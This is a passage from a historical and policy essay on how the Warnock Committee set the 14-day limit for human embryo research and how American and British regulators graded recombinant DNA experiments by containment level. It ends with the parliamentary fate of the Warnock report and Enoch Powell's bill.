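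Funding is a more revealing sign, because an organiser who wants informed criticism has to pay for some of it. The regulators who reviewed the later Mackenzie pipeline copied Berger's procedure. The Canadian government offered 1.5 million Canadian dollars in three phases to help people take part, according to Petroleum News' *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding*. The first phase gave 16 recipients 116,515 dollars, an average of about 7,300 each, although the companies' impact statement ran to thousands of pages. A spokeswoman for Alternatives North, a campaign group, said independent groups could not study the project seriously on that budget. She thought this left the review largely to two governments that already supported the pipeline.

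The transcripts of Berger's hearings are public, so anyone can compare what villagers told him with what he recommended. Readers can't do this for the Warnock Committee, because the submissions it received were not published. An inquiry can easily avoid this problem by printing the main objections it heard, with its reply to each.

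## Setting a fixed limit: the 14-day rule for embryo research

Chapter 11 of the Warnock Committee's report summarises the main arguments for and against research on human embryos. The members could not settle those arguments, but they proposed a rule that a court could apply. Nobody would be allowed to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

### Three views of the embryo

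The organisations that wrote to the committee were about evenly split on embryo research. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, studied 97 submissions that touched on the subject and counted 36 against it, 33 in favour and 28 with no clear position. Individuals who wrote in were much more likely to object. The sociologist Sarah Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, describes a tally that members saw in November 1983, which listed 284 letters objecting to experiments on embryos, 123 opposing IVF or surrogacy, and eight supporting IVF.

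Many opponents of embryo research held that the embryo is a person from fertilisation and should have a person's full protection. The Catholic bishops' committee on bioethics called it a human being with potential rather than a potential human being. Some secular bodies also opposed the research. The law faculty at Southampton University wanted Parliament to ban it. The Association of Liberal Lawyers suspected that the idea of life starting at implantation, when the embryo attaches to the womb, was designed to permit unrestricted experiments.

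Other opponents objected that an embryo cannot consent. The Royal College of General Practitioners added that the genetic parents were too emotionally vulnerable to consent on its behalf. Hammond-Browning answers that a newborn baby cannot consent either, yet the law allows some research on young children with somebody else's permission. This answers the objection about consent but does not resolve the underlying disagreement, because people who regard the embryo as a person would not let a parent agree to its destruction.

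At the other extreme, some people gave the embryo no special status. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, they held that moral standing depends on features and capacities that an embryo lacks. On this view, an embryo is a collection of cells that scientists may use as long as the work is useful.

The gradualist view fell between these positions, holding that an embryo has little moral standing at first and gains more as it develops. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis thought an embryo's value might rise from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth. The Council would allow research in the earliest stages if it aimed to prevent suffering and had a good prospect of eventually saving lives. Hammond-Browning found no other submission that expressed this view so clearly, though the committee's majority ended up close to it. However, if an embryo's value rises smoothly,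 gradualism does not identify a day on which research must stop.

The committee declined to choose among the three. Early on, members agreed that the question of when life begins was "a matter of belief as much as science". In the report they called the possible answers "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" and went straight to how people ought to treat an embryo.

### The first two weeks of development

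A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and within a few days it becomes a solid ball. The ball hollows out, and its cells take on different roles. Most will form the placenta and the membranes around the fetus, and only a small cluster on the inside can produce the fetus itself. The embryo begins to implant in the womb after five or six days and finishes after eleven or twelve.

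Part of the inner cluster then forms a flat disc. At about 14 or 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc, and cells begin to form the three layers from which all the body's organs develop. Until the streak forms, an embryo can split into identical twins, or two embryos can merge into one. After about 15 days neither can happen, so the streak also shows how many individuals there will be.

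Anne McLaren explained all this to the committee. She was a member only because the geneticist Walter Bodmer could not accept an invitation. Warnock remembered McLaren's presentation at the second meeting, in November 1982, and praised her diagrams and her "genius as a teacher". *A 14-day limit for bioethics* quotes McLaren's later remark that if she had to pick the stage at which "I began being me", it would be this one.

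McLaren also wrote a discussion paper for her colleagues, "Where to Draw the Line?", which described every stage that anyone had suggested as a limit. Franklin found the committee's files in a government repository in Lancashire in 2016, but the paper was missing. She thinks it was the basis for a two-page annex that officials prepared for the members. The annex shows development in twelve drawings, the last four of which show the embryonic disc. Officials also used a new term in the briefing papers, "the embryo proper", for the few cells that become the fetus. At their first meeting, the members had used "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the eighth week.

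Franklin's attribution is plausible but unproven. The handwriting on the drawings is not McLaren's, and an official whom Franklin asked in 2016 could not remember where they came from. But McLaren published an article in 1984 with the same title as the lost paper and much the same argument as the annex.

The change of vocabulary helped supporters of research. Once members thought of the fetus as coming from a small part of the embryo at a particular time, they had a reason to treat the first two weeks differently. Supporters later called the embryo in this period a "pre-embryo", and opponents attacked the distinction.

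### Where the number came from

Scientists and doctors had proposed 14 days before the Warnock Committee did. In 1979 an ethics board that advised the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare recommended that nobody keep embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or the stage at which they finish implanting. At the time this seemed more than long enough for research, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. In Britain the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the British Medical Association published guidelines with the same limit while the committee was sitting. Some submissions to the committee endorsed the MRC's figure, while others suggested 21 days or the start of implantation.

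Officials gave the members three possible limits: the start of implantation, the end of implantation, and 14 days. They warned that such limits were "somewhat arbitrary", because supporters often based them on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, and a technical breakthrough could invalidate that reasoning. The members needed a reason that would still hold if laboratory methods improved.

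The committee spent its whole meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research. Its secretary, the civil servant Jenny Croft, had expected "considerable difficulty" but reported the most constructive meeting so far. She told the Home Office that the limit would probably be much earlier than the 20 days its chief inspector had suggested. On 8 December the members chose 14 days. According to the minutes, some proposed this limit because they thought scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The minutes also record that by then an embryo in the womb would have finished implanting and the primitive streak would have just begun to form.

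These minutes suggest that the members took a number already under discussion and used the biology to defend it. The biology still influenced the outcome. Croft recalled in 2008 that an argument about individuality had persuaded most of the committee. A disc may develop one streak, two or none, and nobody can tell which before the streak forms.

In October 1983 Croft wrote in an internal memo that Warnock had privately told officials she could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. But Croft thought Warnock recognised that public feeling was strong enough to require controls and probably a cut-off.

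### The case for a barrier and a calendar

The committee began its argument for a limit in the foreword. Its members accepted that moral feelings about the new techniques differed widely, but observed that people generally wanted some principles to govern them. "There must be some barriers that are not to be crossed", they wrote, adding that a society with no limits in such matters would have no moral scruples. According to Hansard, ministers read the passage about barriers to the House of Lords that October.

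The political setting made this argument more useful. Michael Mulkay's sociological study *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) places the committee's appointment at the start of a conservative backlash against the reforms of the 1960s. Anti-abortion groups such as LIFE and the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children led this backlash and regarded IVF as part of the same fight. A promise that scientists would behave responsibly was unlikely to reassure many people in that climate, so the committee needed a limit that the public could see and the law could enforce.

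The committee set the limit as a number of days, which could be marked off on a calendar. Warnock explained the choice to Franklin and Martin Johnson in 2008. Anyone who went past the limit would be committing a crime, so it had to be beyond dispute. "It was no good having a developmental point", she said, because another scientist might find a different point that seemed more important, or somebody might claim that a particular embryo was developing late.

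Counting days works for an embryo in a dish because the laboratory staff know when they mixed the egg and sperm. An inspector can check the records instead of judging through a microscope whether a faint line has appeared. The committee did not count time in the freezer, because freezing stops an embryo's development.

The committee considered 14 days a sensible place to stop research on biological grounds, and it expressed the limit as a number to meet the needs of criminal law. In December 1983 the members had meant to mention implantation and the primitive streak as well as the 14 days, but people remembered the number.

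### The recommendations and the dissents

The government published the report on 18 July 1984. Franklin counts 64 recommendations, though Lord Ennals, an opposition spokesman giving a personal view, gave the Lords a figure of 63. In outline, the committee proposed that:

- a new statutory body should license and inspect infertility clinics and embryo research, and advise ministers on new developments;
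- clinics should be able to offer IVF and donated sperm, eggs and embryos under licence, with no more than ten children from any one sperm donor and a ten-year limit on storing embryos;
- researchers should need a licence to use embryos, should not keep them beyond 14 days and should never place an embryo used in research in a woman's womb;
- Parliament should make it a crime to use embryos without a licence or to put a human embryo in the uterus of another species;
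- Parliament should ban surrogacy agencies and make children born from donated sperm legitimate in law.

Ennals also told the Lords that the members had agreed unanimously on his 63 recommendations. He overlooked two of the three signed dissents, both about embryo research. The other, by Greengross and David Davies, was about surrogacy.

The three opponents of all such research, Marshall, Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, thought it wrong to create something that could become a human person and then "deliberately destroy it". This argument did not require them to claim that the embryo was already a person. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. They were Greengross, the lawyer Scott Baker, the theologian Anthony Dyson and the chair of the Welsh health authority.

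All sixteen committee members wanted the embryo to have some protection in law, and thirteen would allow research on spare embryos for up to 14 days. Only nine, a narrow majority, supported creating embryos for research. The time limit therefore had much wider support than the total of seven dissenters suggests.

Officials had given the members practical reasons to allow the creation of embryos for research. Scientists could do much of the work on other species, but they could prove that a method worked in people only by trying it on human embryos. Studying fertilisation also necessarily produces embryos, so a rule that allowed research only on spare ones would have excluded it. The four dissenters in effect thought these reasons did not justify treating human life purely as a means. Hammond-Browning reports that some organisations that otherwise supported embryo research also had misgivings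 about this recommendation.

The dissents did little to satisfy the strongest opponents. LIFE called the report's treatment of its case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty" and said the dissenters' objections were weak because they avoided strict principle.

### The philosophers' objections

John Harris, a philosopher who supported embryo research, thought the primitive streak was irrelevant. If the potential to become a person is what matters, an embryo has it both before and after the streak forms. The streak only shows how many people might result. Harris also called it an evasion to go straight to the question of how people should treat the embryo, because nobody can answer it without first deciding what a person is.

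The first objection is strong. Twinning shows that an early embryo is not yet one particular individual, but it doesn't follow that destroying it is harmless. By the opponents' reasoning, destroying an embryo that might have become twins prevents two lives instead of one. The argument from individuality can reassure people who already think an embryo's moral standing grows as it develops, but it gives those who believe in full protection no reason to change their minds.

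The Oxford philosopher Michael Lockwood looked for a different boundary in *Moral Dilemmas in Modern Medicine* (1985), which he edited. He argued that a person's identity depends on the continued existence of the parts of the brain that support a mental life. He would not say that he had once been an embryo without a brain, so a 14-day-old embryo was not yet the person who might develop from it. This boundary has an advantage over the primitive streak because it is based on something about people that plainly matters. It also implies that the committee's limit was earlier than necessary. Lockwood found most of the recommendations "eminently sensible" but thought they contained little of philosophical interest.

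R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had taught moral philosophy at Oxford, was more concerned that the committee had not given enough argument to show a doubter why its conclusions were right. He thought disputes over when human life begins were unhelpful, and wanted policymakers to ask how each possible law would affect everyone's interests.

The committee had partly anticipated him, writing in its foreword that moral questions involve "not only a calculation of consequences, but also strong sentiments" about the activities themselves. Harris replied that not every strong feeling is a moral one or deserves respect. He is right that a feeling does not prove an action wrong, but a committee designing a law for people who have these feelings has to take them into account, because they will affect whether Parliament passes the law and whether the public trusts the laboratories. Hare's method would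 also have been hard to use in 1984, when nobody could say what embryo research would achieve.

### Was the line simply convenient?

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes how critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since nobody could show a moral difference between a 13-day embryo and a 15-day one. Supporters of embryo research wanted it to continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive, while opponents wanted to stop all of it.

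Croft came close to agreeing with the critics. She told Franklin and Johnson that justifying 14 days was "a bit tortuous" and that the position was not really justifiable intellectually in the long run. The committee could not just say that embryos died by then anyway, because someone might find a way to keep one alive for 21 days.

Warnock answered that it was essential to have a line. She denied that the committee had ever described embryos before and after the fourteenth day as completely different. The members had described an embryo's development to explain why they set the limit there. She wanted an outcome that was "if not right then at least all right" for the largest number of people.

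Her answer is a good one for anybody who thinks moral standing increases with development. Similarly, election officials need a specific voting age, and 18 is reasonable even though people don't become wise on that birthday, while eight or forty would be absurd. There were biological reasons to stop research around the end of implantation and the start of the streak, but they could not settle whether the limit should be 13 days or 15. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* goes further and denies that the choice was arbitrary at all, since both the American board and the Warnock Committee gave specific reasons for it.

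The 14-day limit cannot satisfy people who reject the idea that an embryo's moral status increases as it develops. Those who think the embryo is a person from the start see the limit as permission to kill for 14 days, while those who think it has no moral standing see a criminal penalty that protects nobody. At most, both groups could accept the committee's procedure while condemning its result, as the three dissenters did when they signed a report that contained their objections.

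Franklin thinks Warnock and McLaren were right about the law but partly mistaken about how to defend it. She describes their work as translating embryology into something legislators could use. In her view, laws depend on lines that people can change, so calling one arbitrary is not a serious criticism. But she thinks that by presenting the line as a biological fact, the committee drew attention away from the social agreement behind it, and every argument about the primitive streak then looked like an argument against the law. She would rather defend such a limit openly as a social decision. Franklin and Jackson (2024), in *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, likewise credit the rule's stability to social as well as scientific principles.

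Her suggestion is more honest, but it would have been risky in 1984. If the committee had admitted that it picked a number largely to reassure the public, the public might not have been reassured. Members of Parliament also needed a reason to give constituents who asked why the limit was 14 days and not four.

### What the limit cost researchers

The committee proposed the limit when no scientist could reach it. Researchers could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for only about a week until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days. So for more than thirty years scientists gave up nothing by obeying the limit, and no laboratory had an unfinished project to lose or a product on sale. Pressure to extend the limit has grown since 2016.

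The British Humanist Association saw this as a reason to have no legal limit. It argued that a limit that restrained current research would be unjustified, while one beyond current technique would be irrelevant and might do damage later. But even a limit that did not yet restrain research let the public know in advance where scientists would have to stop, and it required anyone who wanted to go further to ask Parliament before a laboratory had established the practice.

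Other groups disliked putting the number in a statute. The Association for Spina Bifida and Hydrocephalus thought it too rigid, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to control the time limit. Ministerial control would have made the limit easier to correct but less reassuring, since a minister could have changed it with much less public argument.

Researchers could also accept the limit more easily because most of the useful work then in prospect, such as improving IVF and finding out why early embryos fail, concerned the first few days. Embryonic stem cells, which scientists first obtained from human embryos in 1998, come from an embryo about five days old. If the committee had needed to stop work at three days, laboratories would have resisted the same argument about barriers much more strongly.

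Researchers also had few specific successes to defend in 1984. According to Mulkay, the control of genetic disease was a minor theme in the early debates and became central only later. Accepting a fixed limit was one of the few things scientists could immediately offer a doubtful public.

The 14-day rule limited how long researchers could use an embryo, but the committee left the licensing body to decide what researchers could do in that time and whether each project was worth doing. Before choosing this arrangement, the members read a briefing on how Britain controlled animal experiments, dangerous pathogens and genetic manipulation, where the risk varied between experiments and a single numerical limit would not have worked.

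## Setting graded rules: laboratory containment for recombinant DNA

American and British officials sorted recombinant DNA experiments into grades by their estimated danger and set stricter precautions for the higher grades. A single 14-day limit works for human embryos because they develop at much the same pace, but recombinant DNA experiments had no common measure of that kind. A researcher might put DNA from a harmless bacterium into *E. coli* one month and DNA from a tumour virus the next, and in 1976 nobody had measured the danger of either. The officials knew that many of their estimates were guesses, so they also needed a way to revise them.

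### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The RAC debated three versions of the rules over a year and a half. NIH director Donald Fredrickson announced the final Guidelines on 23 June 1976. Federal law normally required an environmental review first, but Fredrickson went ahead without one because dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while laboratories had no rules.

The review followed that autumn. In a draft, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), officials conceded that the hazards were speculative and that their confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Those scientists thought an escape was highly improbable and would do little or no harm if it happened.

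Maxine Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that precautions had to be at least as strict as those for the most dangerous organism that supplied DNA. She adds that, as the Asilomar statement had proposed, they would start strict, and the NIH would relax them only when it had substantial new information.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 meant the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as cabinets with a protective flow of air and rooms at lower pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility like those used for the most dangerous germs. Every level required staff training in the hazards and a plan for accidents.

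Biological containment, the idea that Brenner had promoted at Asilomar, relied on bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. K-12 does not usually settle in the human gut, but it can survive the journey through it, and on the way it might pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria. The levels dealt with this risk as follows:

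- EK1 was K-12 itself, with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves or with comparable viruses that infect bacteria.
- EK2 was a version that researchers had weakened further. Tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the introduced genes would survive outside special laboratory conditions.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

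By January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. The main EK2 strain, χ1776, came from the laboratory of Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama and a member of the RAC. It could not grow without nutrients that are scarce in the gut, and bile salts killed it.

Each experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier would still stand if the other failed. Singer's summary gives these requirements for work in *E. coli*:

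| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Random fragments from primates, including humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Random fragments from other mammals or birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Random fragments from cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Random fragments from harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Random fragments from harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |
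| Animal viruses | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Researchers could use less strict containment if they learned more about the DNA. Random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2, because an unknown harmful gene might be among them. If the researcher first purified the wanted fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the researcher had a single, thoroughly studied clone from the original mixture, P2 and EK1 were enough.

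The RAC had put primate DNA near the top because human cells might be able to use primate genes and primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Since no EK3 system existed, anyone cloning random human DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* needed little containment, on the reasoning that the same combinations had probably already occurred in nature.

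The NIH prohibited some work at any level of containment. Researchers could not clone DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from tumour viruses of moderate risk, and they could not clone genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum toxin. They also could not make a plant disease more virulent, give microbes a drug resistance that might undermine treatment, or release an engineered organism into the environment. The NIH forbade cultures of more than ten litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product, though the RAC could allow exceptions that would directly benefit society.

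### Who had to obey

The 1976 Guidelines were a condition of NIH funding and had no other legal force. The scientist in charge of a project had to assess the hazards, train the staff and report accidents. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to certify its facilities, and the NIH panels that judged grant applications also checked the proposed precautions.

By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the Guidelines to their own grants. An interagency committee later won agreement from all the federal agencies concerned, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The Guidelines still did not bind companies that spent their own money. Singer expected most of these companies to comply voluntarily. Congress considered bills to compel them but passed none.

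Industrial researchers praised the safety aspects of the rules but complained about their effects. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977) includes their complaint about *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make most antibiotics. Work with these bacteria required P4 facilities, which the companies said did not exist, and a certified weakened strain, which nobody had yet developed. A rule that set containment requirements for each experiment could thus amount to a ban if nobody could meet them.

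### The Ashby and Williams working parties

Britain also responded to the Berg letter in *Science*, but with a different kind of control. Within a month of the letter, the research councils had set up a review and the Medical Research Council had told its staff to observe the pause, according to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. Taylor was an official at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator.

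Lord Ashby, a botanist, chaired the review and reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. The working party concluded that the techniques promised great benefits and that their use should continue under rigorous safeguards. According to Hansard (1975), it recommended a code of practice, a central advisory service and training, and thought that legal controls would be "unreasonably difficult" to introduce. The report caused little stir. In *Tailored genes*, a column in *The Spectator*, Dixon (1975) found only one sensational headline and suggested that people preoccupied with the country's finances did not want to worry about science as well.

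Ministers received comments mainly from scientific bodies, which generally agreed with Ashby but were divided over legal controls. In August 1975 the government appointed a second working party under Robert Williams, the director of the Public Health Laboratory Service. Its members had to draft the code and consider whether the controls that another committee had just proposed for dangerous pathogens would suit some of this work. Ministers asked scientists to postpone the most hazardous experiments until Williams reported.

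They also wanted the working party to consult employers and trade unions. The unions had an interest because technicians would handle the bacteria every day and would be among the first people infected. That December, the Labour MP Doug Hoyle asked what arrangements Williams had made to consult the unions, and specifically ASTMS, which represented many laboratory staff (Hansard, 1975).

Williams's report in the summer of 1976 set out a code that matched levels of precaution to degrees of hazard, much as the NIH had done. Singer judged that Britain defined the lower levels somewhat more strictly than the United States did, and the highest level apparently less strictly. Laboratories would begin an experiment only "with the knowledge and agreement" of a central group, according to Hansard (1976), but Williams prohibited nothing outright. The arrangement would be voluntary at first, and regulations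 would require laboratories to notify the group of their plans.

### GMAG and the 1978 regulations

That central group was GMAG. Its first chairman was Gordon Wolstenholme, and its task was to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard (1976)). Scientists sat with trade union nominees, employers' representatives and members who spoke for the public interest, so the people most exposed to an accident had a say in how the group classified experiments. GMAG also encouraged laboratories to set up their own safety committees.

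The regulations were not in place until 1978, and they did little more than require anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both GMAG and the HSE. They were effective because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already obliged every employer to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, and HSE inspectors could use GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory had done so. This gave GMAG's advice legal weight without Parliament having to vote on details such as safety cabinets. The act also covered private companies, which the American rules did not.

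In June 1978, before the regulations came into force, the MP Leo Abse asked why they dealt only with notification and not with the use of the products of genetic manipulation. A minister replied that the 1974 act already covered those hazards (Hansard, 1978). A decade later the HSE decided that the 1978 regulations were inadequate, partly because they covered making a modified organism but not what people did with it afterwards. New regulations in 1989 brought industrial use and release into the environment under statutory control.

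### Access, expression and damage

The early British and American codes both graded DNA largely by the organism it came from. This was convenient, but a monkey's gene for an ordinary structural protein is no more dangerous than a frog's. Sydney Brenner proposed that GMAG should ask how an experiment could hurt somebody, and the group published a scheme along these lines in 1978.

Harm requires a chain of three events. The bacteria or their DNA must get into a person and reach cells they could affect (access), the foreign gene must work and make its product (expression), and the product must injure the person (damage). Under the scheme, assessors gave each event a probability, multiplied the three together, and used the result to choose one of four containment categories. A smaller result meant a lower category.

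Suppose a team wants to clone the gene for a human hormone in a weakened strain of K-12. The round figures here are only illustrative. The assessors put access at one in a million, because the strain hardly ever survives in the gut. They put expression at one in a thousand, because the team has done nothing to make a human gene work in bacteria. They also put damage at one in a thousand, because the hormone would do harm only if enough of it reached the right tissue. The product is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹², or one in a million million.

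If the team adds a bacterial control sequence so that the cells will make the hormone, the expression factor rises to 1 and the product of the factors rises to 10⁻⁹. The team may then need a stricter category, or it could get back to 10⁻¹² by choosing a host that is a thousand times less likely to survive. Under the NIH table of 1976, random fragments of human DNA needed P4 or an EK3 system that did not exist, whether or not the bacteria could use any of the genes.

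The scheme made people state their assumptions, so a trade unionist who doubted the figure for access could challenge it without disputing the whole classification. But multiplication compounds errors, so if each of the three estimates is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. The calculation is valid only if each estimate assumes that the previous step has already happened, and a result such as 10⁻¹² looks like a measurement even though it is the product of three opinions. The scheme was a reasonable way to rank experiments but a poor guide to how often accidents would happen.

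British laboratories used versions of the scheme for years, but the University of York now tells its researchers that the scheme is no longer sufficient. It mainly showed whether a foreign gene might make a host strain more hazardous, and it often failed to indicate the right containment, especially as genetic modifications became more complex.

### The evidence from Falmouth, Ascot and the mice

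In June 1977 the NIH brought people who had worked on epidemic disease to a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Anderson had found that experience lacking in Asilomar's plasmid group. They reviewed what was known about K-12, including deliberate attempts to make it dangerous. Researchers had given it genes that help other strains of *E. coli* cause disease, but it had not become a pathogen. Causing an epidemic takes many traits working together, and K-12 had lost several of them during its decades in the laboratory.

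Sherwood Gorbach, the specialist in gut infections who chaired the workshop, told Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Some objected that his summary left out their remaining worry, that K-12 might pass its plasmids to ordinary gut bacteria. The agreement concerned whether the laboratory strain itself could spread, and the evidence on that was strong.

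In January 1978, virologists met at Ascot, England, to consider the experiments that had started the dispute, the cloning of animal virus DNA in bacteria. They concluded that the work was generally no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and probably less so. A piece of viral DNA inside a weakened bacterium lacks the virus particle's means of entering animal cells.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH tested this directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Polyoma suited the test because very small amounts infect mice, yet it appears not to infect humans, since people exposed to it do not develop antibodies. Their team joined the virus's complete DNA to plasmids and put them into weakened K-12. Under P4 conditions, they fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them, then looked for signs of infection.

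The mice that received the live bacteria did not become infected. Purified plasmid DNA carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice either, although the same viral DNA was infectious once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid. Some mice did become infected when the team injected them with a virus that infects bacteria, into which they had put two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, though far less readily than with polyoma itself.

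These results, published in *Science* in March 1979, made it look much less likely that gut bacteria would spread a tumour virus, as had been feared in 1971. But the experiment tested one virus in one kind of host, so it could not show what would happen with a gene for a hormone or a toxin. Bacteria carrying such a gene might do harm without anything infecting the animal's cells.

### How the rules came down

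The NIH had already begun to relax the rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss, who had built the weakened strain, wrote in 1977 that work with K-12 was harmless and that the requirements for it should be eased. Several of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause had reached similar conclusions. By 1978 American laboratories had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA.

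The NIH released revised Guidelines in December 1978. They lowered containment for most experiments, exempted some kinds altogether and let the director make exceptions to the prohibitions. From January 1980 researchers could do most K-12 work at P1, and in 1981 the NIH exempted most of it from the Guidelines. In 1982 the NIH replaced the remaining prohibitions with a requirement for RAC review and NIH approval. The RAC also rejected a proposal that year to make all the Guidelines voluntary.

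In Britain, GMAG's scheme moved much routine work into lower categories. The government replaced GMAG in 1984 with a committee that advised the HSE, because the technique was moving from research laboratories into industry. The 1989 regulations still required advance notice of releases into the environment, work in the two highest laboratory categories and the riskier kinds of industrial production. Low-risk work now included large-scale production with organisms chosen because they could not survive or compete outside the factory. For low-risk work, a site that had notified the HSE once needed only to send an annual return.

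### Premature or overdue?

Some critics had never accepted the choice of *E. coli*. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote about a Dr. Frankenstein producing "little biological monsters" (quoted in Fogelman, 1987, *Regulating Biotechnology Research*). Singer and Berg replied in the same journal. Chargaff's language was extravagant, but he had a practical point about working with a relative of bacteria that live in every human gut. The Guidelines included arguments against using the K-12 strain and urged researchers to develop other hosts.

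Robert Sinsheimer, who headed biology at the California Institute of Technology, objected more broadly. He warned that biologists had become "the custodians of great and terrible power", according to Time, and worried about moving genes across barriers that evolution had kept in place. Experiments on mice could not have settled that concern in a year or two.

Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued against the relaxation in *Nature* in 1979. They said that the polyoma results were less reassuring than the NIH suggested, since some of the recombinant DNA had infected mice, and that the tests left many possible hazards unexamined. In *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright describes the 1977–78 revision as a "policy reversal". She argues that the expert meetings had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, the question with the most comforting answer. In her account, this happened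 while Congress was threatening legislation and companies were becoming interested.

Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* attributed the scientists' change of mind to their careers, arguing that people who stood to gain publications, appointments and entry to business circles would weigh the risks differently from most working people. That is a fair reason to want outsiders on the RAC, and Califano had just added some. Career interests explain less about the change of mind, because many of the same scientists had asked for the pause in 1974, when they had just as much to gain from carrying on.

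On the other side, James Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". Others complained that the NIH had applied precautions designed for E. coli K-12 to unrelated microbes. A revised version of the rules required hosts that were unlikely to survive in nature, even if the species had never harmed anybody. That requirement was a response to fears about a gut bacterium, and it made much less sense for a harmless soil bacterium.

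The evidence supports relaxing containment for K-12 experiments, which were most of the work at the time. The critics were right that the NIH had never said in advance what evidence would be enough. It had set a numerical limit for EK2 strains, one survivor in 100 million, but the Guidelines required only "substantial" information before anyone lowered a containment level. As a result, both sides could read the same mouse experiment as support for their position. If the RAC had written down in 1976 which results would justify which reductions, Rosenberg and Simon would have had a standard for judging its decisions.

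The K-12 studies also had little bearing on organisms meant for release. Around 1990, as field trials of engineered crops multiplied, Taylor wrote that the debate had in many respects returned to where it was in 1976, because neither scientists nor regulators had enough experimental experience to give reasonable answers in every case.

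## From report to binding law

Once an inquiry has reported, nobody has the job of defending it. Its members return to their own work, and the recommendations pass to ministers who may not have wanted them. Lord Norton, who chaired a House of Lords committee on inquiries, told peers that an inquiry then "ceases to exist" and "relies on others to act", Civil Service World reported.

An inquiry held before any disaster is especially easy for a government to ignore. Bereaved families may campaign for decades to make ministers act on a report, but a technology that has hurt nobody has no such campaigners, and a government that does nothing faces no immediate consequences. For most of the six years after the Warnock Committee reported, it was uncertain whether its main recommendations would become law.

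### The reception of the Warnock report

Ministers made no promises. In October 1984 Kenneth Clarke, the health minister, told the Commons that the government had received over 150 letters from MPs, ten from organisations and over 180 from the public, and that it would decide what to do in light of the public and parliamentary response (Hansard, 1984).

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the two debates that autumn firmly opposed embryo research, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). The Earl of Halsbury called the research "murder in a moral sense". Lord Rawlinson thought the report defective because it had not dealt with the basic moral principle. The committee's refusal to say when life begins was now its opponents' main complaint.

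One recommendation did become law quickly. In January 1985 newspapers reported that Kim Cotton, a British woman, had been paid through a commercial agency to have a baby for a couple abroad. By July Parliament had passed an act banning commercial surrogacy agencies. Few MPs wanted to defend the agencies, and the Cotton case gave the public a concrete example.

### Enoch Powell's bill

On 5 December 1984 Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former health minister, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It would have banned creating or using human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. Thatcher (1985), then prime minister, explained in *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to Constituents* that doctors would need the secretary of state's authority for each woman they treated by IVF, and that the bill would reject the independent licensing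 body that the Warnock Committee had proposed.

MPs debated the bill on 15 February 1985. That day one of them presented the last batch of a petition with 2 million signatures, which campaigners had collected in less than two months. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), the MP called the petition the largest since the Chartists petitioned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s. The Commons backed the bill by 238 votes to 66.

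A majority of that size would have been enough for a government bill, but Powell was a backbencher. Backbenchers' bills compete for a few Fridays a year, so determined opponents can use up the time. The bill passed its committee stage, but on 7 June it failed to get the extra time it needed. Dennis Skinner, a Labour MP, helped block it by moving the formal motion for a by-election, which took precedence over other business. Opponents also presented 13 petitions that day, with 4,065 signatures in all.

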